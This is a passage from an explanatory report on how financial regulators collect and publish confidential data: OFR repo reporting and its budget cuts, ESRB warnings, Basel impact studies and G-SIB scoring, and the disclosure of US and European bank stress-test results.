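| Who reports | Nine dealers | Brokers, dealers and other financial firms with more than $10 billion of this borrowing, including guarantees |
| How often | One survey | Daily |
| What it revealed | Lending terms at the nine dealers | The size of the segment, and who lends to whom |

The rule's first group was expected to contain about 40 firms. A fact sheet from the Office of Financial Research (2024) lists 32 items that these firms must report for each transaction, including the names of the lender and borrower. Broker-dealers began reporting in December 2024. The Office of Financial Research (2025) gave the second group, a wider range of financial companies, 90 extra days to start reporting, and had the full data from July 2025.

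The Office of Financial Research's *Sizing the U.S. Repo Market* (2025) put this segment at $5.0 trillion a day in the third quarter of 2025, out of a repo market of $12.6 trillion. The OFR's 2022 estimate for the segment was just over $2 trillion, but its new figure for the whole market was only about $700 billion above earlier estimates. Most of the repo that the second group added was in foreign currencies. The headline in the trade publication Risk.net, *Opaque NCCBR market twice as big as regulators expected*, therefore doesn't mean that regulators had overlooked trillions of dollars of borrowing against Treasury bonds.

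The OFR has since combined the new records with its older ones. *Who Participates in Repo?* (Cenicola, Friedrichs and colleagues, 2026) uses the combined records to show which types of institution lend more than they borrow. A regulator could also use them to look for a fund that has borrowed from many dealers at once, which was impossible with the pilot.

### When does a European warning become public?

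The ESRB publishes some warnings and keeps others secret. A simple majority of its General Board can adopt a warning, but publication needs two thirds of the votes cast. If all 37 voting members voted, 19 could adopt a warning, but 25 would be needed to publish it. Before the vote on publication, the ESRB must tell the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, in time for it to react. The ESRB also informs the authority or government concerned of the decision in advance, and that body may publish a reply.

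The General Board decides case by case whether to keep a warning secret, because the regulation doesn't list reasons for secrecy. One obvious reason is that publishing a warning could start a run. Unpublished warnings still go to the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the EU supervisory agencies, all under confidentiality rules. A warning that an emergency may be developing is always confidential and goes to the Council. The ESRB's annual report covers only the warnings the ESRB has decided to publish, so outsiders may never learn how often it warns in private.

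An ESRB warning describes a danger and requires no answer. A recommendation asks for action by a deadline and needs a two-thirds majority, whether or not it is published. Its recipient must "act or explain", which means telling the ESRB, the Parliament, the Council and the Commission what it has done and justifying anything it has not done. The ESRB cannot fine anybody, but if it finds the answer inadequate, it informs the recipient, those three institutions and the relevant EU agencies. If the recommendation was public, the Parliament can also invite the ESRB's chair to present that finding.

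Germany's housing market is an example. In 2019 the ESRB scored European countries on common indicators such as house prices and household debt, then examined the riskier ones more closely with their national authorities' help. German city homes looked overpriced, and there were signs that banks were lending less strictly. But Germany had no adequate national figures on the size of new mortgages relative to borrowers' incomes, although the ESRB had recommended in 2016 that countries collect them. The ESRB adopted a warning on 27 June 2019 and published it on 23 September, citing the missing data as one of its concerns.

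The ESRB followed this in December 2021 with a recommendation that Germany, among other things, create a legal power to limit mortgages according to the borrower's income, which a 2017 German law had left out. In January 2022 BaFin, the German regulator, announced higher capital requirements for banks, including an extra buffer for home loans. The ESRB did not publish its recommendation until 11 February. The unpublished recommendation may have helped bring about the January measures, but German officials had their own reasons to worry about house prices, and we can't tell from the order of events which mattered more.

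### Do the warned authorities control the warnings?

National central banks, or in some countries another national authority, hold 27 of the ESRB's 37 votes. They also supply much of its data and may have to act on its warnings. A governor whose supervisors have been too lax has a reason to vote against publishing a warning, and other governors may vote the same way if they expect to need a favour later.

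The regulation is meant to limit this by requiring members to act in the interest of the whole EU and take no instructions from governments. It also bars them from holding posts in a central government or the financial industry. National officials also know their own markets, and they may share bad news more readily with a body they belong to. The published warning to Germany shows that a large country can lose the vote or decide not to resist, but outsiders can't count the proposed warnings that failed to get two thirds of the votes.

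The Commission had to report by the end of 2024 on whether the ESRB's mission or organisation needed review. An amendment adopted in October 2025 gave the ESRB a larger role in sharing data, but the regulation as it stood that November still gave it no power to demand data from firms. If one authority has given the ESRB data, another that is legally entitled to the same data can now get them from the ESRB instead of asking the firm again, which should reduce duplicated reporting. The ESRB must also report by November 2027 on the laws that still prevent it from sharing data.

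### How did the OFR lose half its staff?

The OFR's critics in Congress also complained of duplication. Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026) recounts how Republicans tried to all but eliminate the office in 2025, arguing that FSOC could do its own research. The attempt failed because the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision could not go in that year's budget bill. More than 50 academics and former officials, including former chairs of the Federal Reserve, had signed a letter defending the OFR. The repo collection is good evidence against the charge of duplication, since no other regulator had transaction records for that segment.

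The administration then shrank the Office of Financial Research (OFR). In its *Congressional Budget Justification* for 2026, the OFR planned to cut its posts from 196 to 72 and its data purchases and contracts to the legal minimum. By March 2026 about 100 employees remained, and Government Executive reported that more layoffs were due by mid-May. The Treasury presented the cuts as a way to make the office more efficient, but an anonymous employee thought the administration did not want anybody pointing out risks.

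| | Fiscal 2025, actual | Fiscal 2026, estimate | Fiscal 2027, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time posts | 189 | 72 | 72 |
| Posts in the data centre | 29 | 10 | 10 |
| Spending | $100.5 million | $85.5 million | $62.0 million |

These figures come from the Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* for 2027. Spending falls between 2026 and 2027 mostly because one-off costs such as severance pay end. Large financial companies fund the OFR through fees, so the cuts do not reduce the federal deficit.

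The Office of Financial Research (OFR) closed a shared system where FSOC's member agencies could analyse data together, but it kept the repo collection. In October 2025 it also asked to renew its older collection, which covers centrally cleared transactions (*Ongoing Data Collection of Centrally Cleared Transactions*, 2025). Firms still have to report, but far fewer people can check the data or notice anything odd in it.

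By law, no official can require the OFR's director to get testimony approved before giving it to Congress, but the Treasury could still cut the OFR's budget and staff. The ESRB is less exposed to any single government, although it depends on many national authorities for its data.

### What did the power to compel add?

For most of its history, the OFR hardly used its power to demand data. It adopted its first repo rule nine years after Congress created it, and it is not publicly known to have served a subpoena. But the nine dealers in the pilot knew that the OFR could write a rule if they refused, so its power may have influenced even their voluntary answers.

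The OFR's power to compel reporting did not make it quick, either. More than eight years passed between FSOC's first call for repo data and the first reports from this segment. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, began regular collection of housing data in 2023, about seven years after the ESRB's recommendation. These are only two cases, and housing loans are a different problem from repo, but both delays arose largely because officials had to decide what to collect and get the legal authority in place.

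The clearest gain from the rule was in coverage. The pilot was voluntary, so a fund that wanted to hide its borrowing could have used a dealer that stayed out. Under the rule, every firm above the threshold must report daily and name its counterparties. Similarly, the Bundesbank could collect the German figures only after a 2021 regulation required lenders to report. The ESRB does not need its own power to demand data from firms if a national authority has that power and is willing to use it.

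## How are public banking rules set from confidential bank data?

The Basel Committee, like the ESRB, cannot order a bank to hand over data. But before it adopts a rule, it needs to know what the rule would cost, which depends on figures that banks do not publish. It therefore runs a quantitative impact study, in which banks calculate how the proposed rule would affect them and give the results to their national supervisors in confidence. The Committee publishes only totals and averages from the study. For the rule on the extra capital that G-SIBs must hold, however, it publishes each bank's main figures, so outsiders can check most of the calculation.

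### From a workbook to an average

A study has five steps:

1. The Committee writes a workbook and instructions. The Basel Committee's *Basel III monitoring and QIS* page makes both available to anybody, so outsiders know the questions but not the answers.
2. Each bank fills in the workbook for its whole group, recalculating its capital as if the proposed rule already applied. The Committee treats this as voluntary, although some countries make their banks report.
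3. The national supervisor looks for gaps and misunderstandings, and goes back to the bank if something seems wrong.
4. The supervisor sends the data to the Committee's secretariat at the BIS, which pools them. Experts from the member authorities help with the analysis.
5. The Committee uses the results in its negotiations and publishes a summary.

The Basel Committee's *Results of the comprehensive quantitative impact study* (2010) shows how the summary keeps readers from identifying a bank. The Committee calculates averages as if the whole sample were one bank. Suppose bank P has capital of €60 billion and risk-weighted assets of €1,000 billion, a ratio of 6%, while bank Q has €10 billion and €100 billion, a ratio of 10%. The published average would be 70 divided by 1,100, or 6.4%. A reader cannot work out either bank's figures from this average, which depends mostly on the larger bank.

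Most of the charts show the median, the middle half of the banks, and the highest and lowest values, without naming any bank. The highest and lowest values reveal the most, because a rival that already suspects which bank is weakest can learn how weak it is. The 2010 study also reported averages for the whole sample rather than by country. Luxembourg supplied only one bank and Brazil two, so a national average could have exposed a single bank's answers.

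### What the 2010 study found

The study tested Basel III, the package of tougher rules the Committee wrote after the financial crisis. The study used end-2009 accounts from 263 banks in 23 of the Committee's 27 member jurisdictions. Its main measure was common equity Tier 1 (CET1), the capital that absorbs losses first, which consists mostly of shareholders' money and retained profits.

| | Large international banks | Other banks |
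|---|---|---|
| Banks in the study | 94 | 169 |
| Average CET1 ratio before the new deductions and risk weights | 11.1% | 10.7% |
| Average CET1 ratio under Basel III | 5.7% | 7.8% |
| Shortfall against a 4.5% minimum | €165 billion | €8 billion |
| Shortfall against a 7% target | €577 billion | €25 billion |
| Profits after tax in 2009 | €209 billion | €20 billion |

The two measurements differed because the rules had changed, not because any bank had lost money. The new definition of capital excluded items that had been of little use in a crisis, which cut the large banks' CET1 capital by 41.3% on average. Stricter treatment of trading and derivatives also raised their risk-weighted assets by 23%.

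The large banks' average of 5.7% was above the 4.5% minimum, but the banks below the minimum were €165 billion short in total. Other banks' surpluses are not subtracted from a shortfall, because one bank's surplus cannot cover another's losses. At a 7% target, bank P in the example would be €10 billion short, and bank Q's €3 billion surplus would not reduce that amount.

The estimates assumed that banks would not retain profits, sell risky assets or respond in any other way, so they were not forecasts. The Committee also warned that its estimates of the shortfalls might be too low, because it had left out some banks that had poor data but probably had a shortfall. The results for smaller banks depended heavily on which banks took part. In the September follow-up, 59 of the 158 smaller banks came from Germany and none came from the United States, so the study provided little information about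 small American banks.

### Did the results change the rule?

The Basel Committee (2010) called the study's results important factors in designing and calibrating Basel III, alongside its assessment of the effects on the wider economy. The order of events supports this. The Committee published its main proposals in December 2009, and its secretariat received the first results in May 2010. In July the governors and heads of supervision who oversee the Committee softened the definition of capital, letting banks count limited amounts of some assets, such as certain tax credits, that the draft would have excluded. In September they settled on the 4.5% minimum and the 2.5% buffer that together make up the 7% target. The Committee then asked the banks for more data to measure the effect of the revised package.

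The study also helps explain why the governors gave banks until 2019 to meet the full 7%. The large banks could have covered a €165 billion shortfall with less than ten months of their 2009 profits, if they had paid no dividends. Covering €577 billion would have taken almost three years of profits, and many banks would otherwise have had to lend less.

But an impact study can only estimate what a given minimum would cost, not how much capital a bank needs to survive a crisis, so the Committee's choice of 4.5% also depended on other evidence and on bargaining between governments. Outsiders cannot tell how much each influenced the choice.

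They also could not use the study to challenge the decision, because the summary came out in December 2010, after G20 leaders had endorsed the package. The Basel Committee had similarly adopted new rules for banks' trading in July 2009 and published the impact study that October. That study, *Analysis of the trading book quantitative impact study* (2009), found that average capital requirements for trading would rise to two or three times their existing level, with large differences between banks.

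The Committee left itself more room to change its liquidity rule. The large banks had on average only 83% of the easily sold assets that a new 30-day test would require, and the Committee promised to observe the test before enforcing it. In January 2013 it allowed more kinds of assets to count and assumed smaller withdrawals for some deposits. Banks had lobbied for such changes. The confidential data may have supported them, but readers who see only the published averages cannot judge how strong the case was.

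### What do the monitoring reports add?

The Basel Committee turned the study into a regular exercise. It published results for 212 banks in April 2012 (Basel Committee, 2012) and now collects data twice a year, adding worksheets when it wants to test a new proposal.

The Basel Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (March 2026) covers 150 banks as of June 2025, including 101 large international ones. The large banks' average CET1 ratio was 13.9% under the rules then in force and would have been 13.4% under the final version of Basel III. Their minimum Tier 1 capital, a slightly wider measure than CET1, would rise by 1.7% on average. It would rise by 1.0% in Europe and 3.9% outside Europe and the Americas, but fall by 1.7% in the Americas. The whole sample was only €1.0 billion short of the capital it would need.

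A newer report, covering the end of 2025, puts the estimated increase for G-SIBs at 1.8%, the highest since 2023 (Mok, 2026, *Basel III capital hit on G-Sibs jumps sixfold in H2 2025*). The March report had put it at 0.4%, so the "sixfold" in the headline suggests the Committee has since revised the earlier figure.

Such revisions are common, and outsiders have to take them on trust. The Basel Committee (2025) published one report on 23 October and reissued its results on 18 November because one jurisdiction had corrected its data. The correction changed one of the report's main findings, the reported average impact of the final rules on large banks. Outside analysts could not have found the mistake by redoing the calculation, because they did not have the banks' own answers. The Committee deserves some credit for announcing the correction, but readers cannot know how many errors remain.

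### Working out a G-SIB's surcharge

An outsider can do much more with the G-SIB scores. The Committee uses 13 indicators in five categories, and for each one it calculates the bank's share of the total for a sample of large banks:

**Indicator score = (bank's figure ÷ sample total) × 10,000**

A bank with 2% of the sample's cross-border lending therefore scores 200 on that indicator. The example below uses an invented bank, Bank N, and the real sample totals for the end of 2024 from the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* page. Amounts are in billions of euros.

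| Category and indicator | Bank N | Sample total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size** | | | **200.0** |
| Total exposures | 2,246 | 112,282 | 200.0 |
| **Cross-border activity** | | | **290.1** |
| Claims on other countries | 796 | 26,525 | 300.1 |
| Liabilities to other countries | 610 | 21,778 | 280.1 |
| **Interconnectedness** | | | **230.2** |
| Claims on other financial firms | 283 | 11,305 | 250.3 |
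| Liabilities to other financial firms | 267 | 11,117 | 240.2 |
| Securities the bank has issued | 404 | 20,204 | 200.0 |
| **Services that are hard to replace** | | | **183.3** |
| Securities held for clients | 2,279 | 227,864 | 100.0 |
| Payments | 68,978 | 3,448,906 | 200.0 |
| Share and bond issues underwritten | 273 | 9,105 | 299.8 |
| Trading in bonds | 4,853 | 242,670 | 200.0 |
| Trading in shares and other securities | 5,018 | 250,876 | 200.0 |
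| **Complexity** | | | **250.3** |
| OTC derivatives | 17,897 | 715,872 | 250.0 |
| Assets with no observable market price | 19 | 756 | 251.3 |
| Securities held for trading or sale | 111 | 4,445 | 249.7 |

The two trading rows count as one indicator. Indicators within a category have equal weight, except that underwriting and trading each count half as much as payments or securities held for clients. The Committee also caps the score for hard-to-replace services at 500, but the cap does not affect Bank N.

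Each category makes up a fifth of the final score. The average of the five is 230.8, which the Committee rounds to 231. A bank becomes a G-SIB at 130 points, and each bucket above that is 100 points wide:

- 130 to 229 points: a surcharge of 1% of risk-weighted assets
- 230 to 329 points: 1.5%
- 330 to 429 points: 2%
- 430 to 529 points: 2.5%
- 530 to 629 points: 3.5%

Bank N therefore has a surcharge of 1.5%. If its risk-weighted assets are €800 billion, it must hold an extra €12 billion of CET1 capital.

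BNP Paribas recently moved up a bucket, which will raise its surcharge from 1.5% to 2% in January 2028, according to Gandel's November 2026 report, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*. The decision is based on figures for the end of 2025, according to Boursorama's *BNP Paribas maintenu sur la liste G-SIB de l'ACPR* (2026), so the higher requirement takes effect two years after the measurement.

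### How much of the score can outsiders check?

When the FSB released its 2025 list of G-SIBs, the Basel Committee (2025) published the sample totals and the individual banks' indicators, so anybody can repeat the arithmetic for a real bank. But supervisors can use their judgment to put a bank in a different bucket from the one its score implies, and banks may correct their data between June and August, after publishing the first version. The Committee says these corrections have typically been too small to change a bank's bucket.

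The more detailed figures behind the indicators stay confidential. Under the Basel Committee's *Instructions for the end-2025 G-SIB assessment exercise* (2026), supervisors send these figures to the secretariat with the banks' names, and only a small working group sees them. If a bank doesn't answer, its supervisor has to estimate the figures from public information.

A score also measures a bank's share of the sample rather than the danger it poses. If every bank doubled in size, the scores would stay the same, but governments would face much larger rescues.

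In March 2026 the governors who oversee the Committee endorsed a review of the method's governance and transparency, according to the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026). One change under discussion, raising the €200 billion threshold for publishing the indicators, could reduce public data. The current threshold also covers banks that are too small to be in the scored sample. Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, calculates that a threshold of €350 billion would exempt 24 of these banks, about 60% of them. The scores would not change, but if the exempt banks stopped publishing their indicators, it would be harder to spot one growing into a G-SIB.

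### Would a bank exaggerate the cost of a rule?

A bank that dislikes a proposal has a reason to make it look expensive in an impact study, and it can do so without lying. Under the 30-day liquidity test, for example, a bank has to decide which of its deposits count as stable, and counting fewer makes the test look harder to pass. The 2010 study found that banks in different countries may have interpreted the liquidity instructions differently, which suggests that they had some room to choose but isn't evidence of bad faith.

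National supervisors can check a bank's answers against its regular returns, though the returns help less when the new rule uses definitions that no return has used before. A supervisor may also share its banks' dislike of the rule. But a bank that exaggerates its shortfall tells its own supervisor that it is short of capital, which could bring unwelcome questions.

Outsiders cannot see banks' answers, so it is hard to say how often banks slant them. The Committee could check by comparing banks' estimates with the ratios they reported once the rule applied, after allowing for changes in their business.

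### Shrinking for one day

Gaming the G-SIB score is easier to detect. Many of the indicators are balance sheet figures for a single day, usually 31 December. Bank N could let €20 billion of short-term loans to other financial firms expire just before that date and renew them in January, a practice regulators call window-dressing. These loans are less than 1% of its exposures, but letting them expire would lower its score to 229 and its surcharge to 1%. The bank would need €4 billion less capital, even though it was just as large and connected for the rest of the year.

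Economists have found signs that banks cut activity to lower their systemic importance scores. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, in the ECB working paper *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest* (2019), reported that systemically important banks cut back a range of activities at the end of the year. The cuts were larger at banks with more to gain from a lower score, which the usual late-December lull in many markets would not explain.

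In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed basing most of the indicators on averages over the year. It published its final amendments to curb window-dressing on 16 October 2026, together with a consultation on the wider method (Basel Committee, 2026).

If the Committee averaged four quarter-ends, Bank N's €20 billion cut in December would lower its average by only €5 billion, and the bank would still score 230 and face the higher surcharge. Daily averages would make a brief cut almost useless. The bank could still lower its score by staying smaller all year, but then it really would pose less risk to other banks.

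## What happens when stress-test results are published bank by bank?

The G-SIB tables show outsiders how large and connected a bank is, but not how much it would lose in a recession. A stress test uses confidential data to estimate that loss, and since 2009 supervisors in the United States and Europe have published the results for individual large banks. The first American test helped calm a panic. European supervisors tried the same in 2010 and 2011, but some banks that passed needed rescuing within a year.

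### From a loan book to a capital ratio

A stress test starts with a scenario, which is an invented path for the economy. In this year's Federal Reserve (2026) scenario, American unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by 30% and share prices fall by 58%. The Federal Reserve feeds the scenario and data from the banks' regulatory returns into its own models. The models estimate how much each bank would lose on its loans and trades and how much it would still earn.

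The example below uses an invented bank, Bank S. Its loss rates are the averages that the Federal Reserve projected for 32 banks over nine quarters.

| Bank S's loans | Amount | Loss rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | $60 billion | 1.5% | $0.90 billion |
| Loans to companies | $30 billion | 9.0% | $2.70 billion |
| Credit cards | $10 billion | 17.1% | $1.71 billion |
| All loans | $100 billion | 5.3% | $5.31 billion |

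Suppose Bank S also loses $0.7 billion on its trading, bringing its total losses to about $6.0 billion. Over the same nine quarters it earns $3.5 billion from interest and fees, after paying its running costs. Before tax and dividends, its capital falls by $2.5 billion.

Bank S started with CET1 capital of $9.6 billion and risk-weighted assets of $80 billion, a ratio of 12%. It now has $7.1 billion, or 8.9%, well above the 4.5% minimum. A real test repeats this calculation for every quarter, and the headline figure is the lowest ratio the bank reaches.

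An outsider with Bank S's published accounts could do the same calculation, but would probably get the loss rates wrong. In the 2026 test, the projected loss on company loans ranged from 3.4% at one bank to 48.5% at another, partly because some banks lend to much riskier companies. The supervisor can see these differences in the confidential data, but the published loss rates don't show who the borrowers are.

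### How the United States tested 19 banks in 2009

In early 2009 investors could not tell which of the largest American banks would survive the recession. That February, supervisors began testing the 19 largest banking groups, which held two thirds of the banking system's assets. The team had more than 150 examiners, economists, accountants and other specialists, according to *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* by Bernanke (2009), then chairman of the Federal Reserve.

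Each bank estimated its losses for 2009 and 2010 under two scenarios, one in line with economists' forecasts and one worse. Supervisors gave the banks a range of loss rates for each type of loan and let them go outside it only if they could produce evidence. The supervisors then checked the banks' estimates against their own benchmarks and settled on their own estimates. They published the method on 24 April, two weeks before the results, so that analysts could study it.

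The results came out on 7 May. According to the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), the 19 banks would lose $599 billion in the worse scenario. They and the firms they had bought had already lost about $400 billion. In that scenario, the banks would lose 9.1% of their loans in two years, a higher rate than American banks had suffered in the 1930s.

After these losses, a bank needed Tier 1 capital of at least 6% of its risk-weighted assets at the end of 2010, including 4% in common equity. Nine banks met both targets. The other ten were $185 billion short based on their end-2008 figures, but by May they had reduced the shortfall to $74.6 billion by selling businesses, restructuring their capital and earning more than expected.

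Citigroup's gap fell from $92.6 billion to $5.5 billion. Most of the improvement came from exchanging preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend, for common shares, which absorb losses first. The exchange made more of the bank's existing investors bear its losses, but it brought in no new money. Bank of America had the largest remaining gap, at $33.9 billion.

Supervisors took the "unusual step" of publishing their findings because they thought clear results would help restore confidence. They could also tell investors what would happen to a bank that fell short. It had a month to write a plan for raising capital and until 9 November to carry it out, and if private investors would not supply the capital, the Treasury would. A bad result therefore meant that existing shareholders would own a smaller share of the bank, but it gave depositors little reason to withdraw their money.

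On the day of the deadline, the Federal Reserve (2009) announced that nine of the ten banks had filled their capital gaps. The ten had issued $39 billion of new shares and similar securities, converted $23 billion of preferred shares and gained $9 billion by selling businesses and other assets. The tenth bank, the car lender GMAC, turned to the Treasury's rescue programme for the car industry. The Treasury closed the scheme it had designed for the stress test without investing any money through it. But the 19 banks already had $216 billion from the Treasury, so they did not recover on private money alone.

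### Why did Europe's good results not last?

The European tests covered far more banks and found much smaller gaps.

| | United States, 2009 | Europe, 2010 | Europe, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 19 | 91 | 90 |
| Projected losses over two years | $599 billion | €566 billion | About €400 billion, before trading losses |
| Pass mark | 6% Tier 1 and 4% common equity | 6% Tier 1 | 5% core Tier 1 |
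| Banks below it | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Combined shortfall | $74.6 billion | €3.5 billion | €2.5 billion |
| Public money for weak banks | The US Treasury | National governments | National governments |

The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), an advisory body of national supervisors, coordinated the 2010 test. CEBS (2010) reported that the banks' average Tier 1 ratio would fall from 10.3% to 9.2%. The calculation included €197 billion of capital that governments had put into the banks. Five Spanish savings banks, one German bank and one Greek bank fell below the pass mark.

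Greece had needed emergency loans two months earlier, and investors mainly feared that a government would default on its bonds, but the scenario did not include a default. The BIS's *EU bank stress tests* (2010) explains that the scenario lowered the value of government bonds that banks held for trading, but not of the much larger amount that they planned to keep. National supervisors also defined Tier 1 capital in different ways.

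Two Irish banks, Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland, passed the European stress test in July 2010. In November Ireland had to ask for international loans, largely because of its banks. The following March its central bank told the two banks they needed another €18.5 billion in capital between them, more than five times the shortfall the 2010 test had found in the whole of Europe. Most of the extra capital came from the Irish government, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011).

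The European Banking Authority (EBA), a new EU agency, took over from CEBS and ran a tougher test in 2011. It used a stricter definition of capital, assumed a deeper recession and made banks set money aside for possible losses on the bonds they planned to keep. Even so, only eight banks failed the test.

That figure understates what the 2011 test achieved. The EBA's *2011 EU-wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011) shows that 20 banks would have failed on their end-2010 figures, with a combined shortfall of €26.8 billion. But banks could count any capital they raised by the end of April, and they raised about €50 billion in those four months. Some would have raised capital anyway, and governments supplied a third of the money, but the prospect of failing in public gave weak banks a strong reason to raise it quickly.

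Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that lent to local governments, was among the best performers. Its core Tier 1 ratio fell from 12.1% to 10.4% in the adverse scenario, and only eight banks did better, according to FIRSTonline's *Dexia e le bugie degli stress test*. Three months later Belgium agreed to pay €4 billion for its Belgian arm. Reuters' *Belgian central bank clears two banks after failing ECB test* puts Dexia's loss for 2011 at €11.6 billion, and France and Belgium had to add another €5.5 billion in 2012.

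The European Commission defended the test, arguing that the market for government debt had worsened since July (Agence Europe, *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia*). That was true, but a stress test is supposed to show what happens when markets worsen. A better defence is that the test measured capital, while Dexia's most urgent problem was cash. It had financed long loans with short-term borrowing, and its lenders were pulling out. A high capital ratio did little to protect against this, though few readers of the results would have known that.

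In October 2011 EU leaders agreed on a new exercise. Banks had to value their government bonds at market prices and reach a core Tier 1 ratio of 9% by June 2012, according to the National Bank of Belgium's *Capital buffer exercise 2011* (2011). That December the EBA put the total shortfall at €114.7 billion. The higher target explains much of the difference from the July figure of €2.5 billion, but investors who had doubted that figure had good reason to feel vindicated.

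### Severity, detail and money

The American scenario was not extreme. It assumed average unemployment of 8.9% in 2009, and the actual figure was 9.3%. But supervisors could say that their loss estimates were about in the middle of the range other analysts had published. The European tests left out a default by a member state, which was the event investors feared most. Official EU policy was that no member state would default, so a supervisor who modelled one would have contradicted its own government. In 2012, Greece's private creditors lost more than half the face value of their bonds.

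Publication may make a test milder. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that supervisors generally choose more likely scenarios when they intend to publish the results. In a confidential test, they can explore a disaster without alarming anybody. Published results are therefore less informative about how banks would fare in a disaster.

European supervisors published more detail. The EBA's 2011 release broke down each bank's government bonds by country and maturity, so readers who disagreed with the scenario could try their own. The banks held about €1.8 trillion of EU government debt, equal to 16% of their risk-weighted assets. If all of that debt had lost a tenth of its value, their capital ratios would have fallen by about 1.6 percentage points on average before tax. An analyst could do the same calculation for one bank's Greek bonds. The breakdown was probably more useful than the official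 list of passes, although it also made the official test's omissions easier to see.

In Europe, too, some governments had set up rescue funds for weak banks before the 2010 results, and others promised to pay if necessary. But their own governments had issued about 60% of the EU government debt that banks held in 2011. In a country such as Greece, a fall in government bond prices would have hurt the banks just as the government was losing its ability to rescue them. The US Treasury could still borrow cheaply, so its promise was much easier to believe.

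Supervisors who can't count on having money to rescue failing banks also have a reason to avoid finding too many of them. It is hard to prove that this influenced the European tests, but the rules on what the tests included were open to such pressure.

### Did investors learn anything new?

Economists usually study this question using share prices. An event study compares a bank's return on the day of an announcement with the return expected from the wider market's movement that day. A bank's shares might normally rise by 1.5% when the market rises by 1%. If they instead fall by 0.5% on a results day when the market rises by 1%, the "abnormal" return is minus 2%. A large abnormal return suggests that investors learned something from the announcement.

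Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino used this method on the 2009 test in *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (2014). They found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would need capital, but not how much. Banks with larger capital gaps than investors had expected had worse abnormal returns. This suggests that a list of passes and failures would have given investors little new information without the amounts.

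Nearly every bank passed the later American tests, so the average return is less helpful. If one bank's shares rise by 3% on its result and another's fall by 3%, the average is zero, even though investors learned something about both. In *Evaluating the information in the Federal Reserve stress tests* (2017), Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner avoided this problem by measuring the size of each price change, regardless of direction. They found that prices moved more than usual after the results and that investors traded more. The effect seemed stronger for riskier banks and those with more debt.

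According to the BIS, European banks' shares rose by 2% on the first trading day after the 2010 results, which included those of two Irish banks. The yearly cost of insuring European banks' debt against default fell by 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points. But regulators announced softer plans for Basel III at about the same time, and several banks reported good profits, so the BIS could not isolate the effect of the test over the following weeks.

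*Do stress tests matter?* (2017), a more recent European study by Oana-Maria Georgescu, Marco Gross and two colleagues, examined the 2014 and 2016 results. It found that they contained new information and affected weaker banks' prices more. Investors became better at telling good banks from bad ones. In 2014, though, the ECB published a large review of the banks' loan files on the same day as the stress-test results, so some of the new information came from the review.

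These studies show that investors paid attention to the results, but not that publication made banks safer. The 2009 results came with the Treasury's promise, so we can't tell from share prices whether the figures or the promise relieved investors. All three studies had authors at central banks that run or help to run such tests, so independent replication would be welcome.

### When should a supervisor keep the results secret?

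The case for publication is that it disciplines both banks and supervisors. If lenders charge a weak bank more, its managers have a reason to raise capital or take less risk, as many European banks did in early 2011. Supervisors have to explain themselves if a bank they gave a good mark later fails.

Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra describe the drawbacks of disclosure in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (2014). Banks may find it harder to share risks with each other once everyone knows which ones are weak. Managers may work on passing the test and neglect risks it doesn't cover. Investors may give a public result too much weight because they expect others to react to it, which is how a run can start. And if traders stop doing their own research, supervisors will learn less from market prices. Flannery and his co-authors looked for this last effect in the United States and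 found no sign of it.

Goldstein and Yaron Leitner modelled the damage to risk sharing in *Stress tests and information disclosure* (2018). As with the bank that needed Ben not to know about its loan, secrecy can keep a bank going, but only if investors think well enough of banks in general. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ten banks must each sell an asset for at least $100 million to stay in business, and buyers cannot tell the assets apart. The banks are willing to sell at the average price.

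| What the supervisor publishes | Calm year: six assets worth $110 million, four worth $90 million | Crisis: four worth $110 million, six worth $90 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Buyers pay $102 million, and all ten survive | Buyers pay $98 million, and none survives |
| Every bank's value | Six survive | Four survive |
| The names of two weak banks | All ten could have survived without this | Buyers pay $100 million for the other eight, which survive |

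In the calm year, secrecy is best because buyers judge the banks together and the strong ones make up for the weak. In the crisis it is the worst choice, because buyers suspect every bank. Publishing every result then saves only the four strong banks, while a pass mark that also lets through four weak ones saves eight. This doesn't deceive buyers, who know that half of the banks that pass are weak and set their price accordingly.

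This result is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks a pass should mean that a bank is strong. It also depends on investors trusting the supervisor to fail exactly as many banks as it should. If they suspect that it has passed one more weak bank than it admits, the average for the passing banks falls below $100 million and they all fail. Europe's supervisors struggled to keep that trust after the Irish rescue.

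The model leaves out a government that can pay for repairs. *Runs versus Lemons* (2017), by Miguel Faria-e-Castro, Joseba Martinez and Thomas Philippon, adds one. This government can reveal more because it can step in if bad news starts a run. It may even spend less in the end than a poorer government that has to reveal less. The events of 2009 to 2011 fit this well, but the three economists had them in mind when they built their model.

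Publication should therefore help most when investors already distrust all the banks, the test covers what they are worried about, and the government has money ready for banks that fail. It is most dangerous when the test leaves out those worries or the government has no money ready. In a calm market, the theory favours more secrecy. But the United States has published results every year for more than a decade, and no tested bank is known to have suffered a run because of its result. One likely reason is that the results have nearly always been good.

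### What the latest results include

The most recent tests had good results too.

| | Federal Reserve, 2026 | EBA, 2025 | ECB, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 32 | 64 | 96 |
| Projected losses | $708 billion | €547 billion | €628 billion |
| Fall in average CET1 ratio | 1.6 points | 3.7 points | 4.0 points |
| Average CET1 ratio after stress | 11.2% | 12% | 12.0% |

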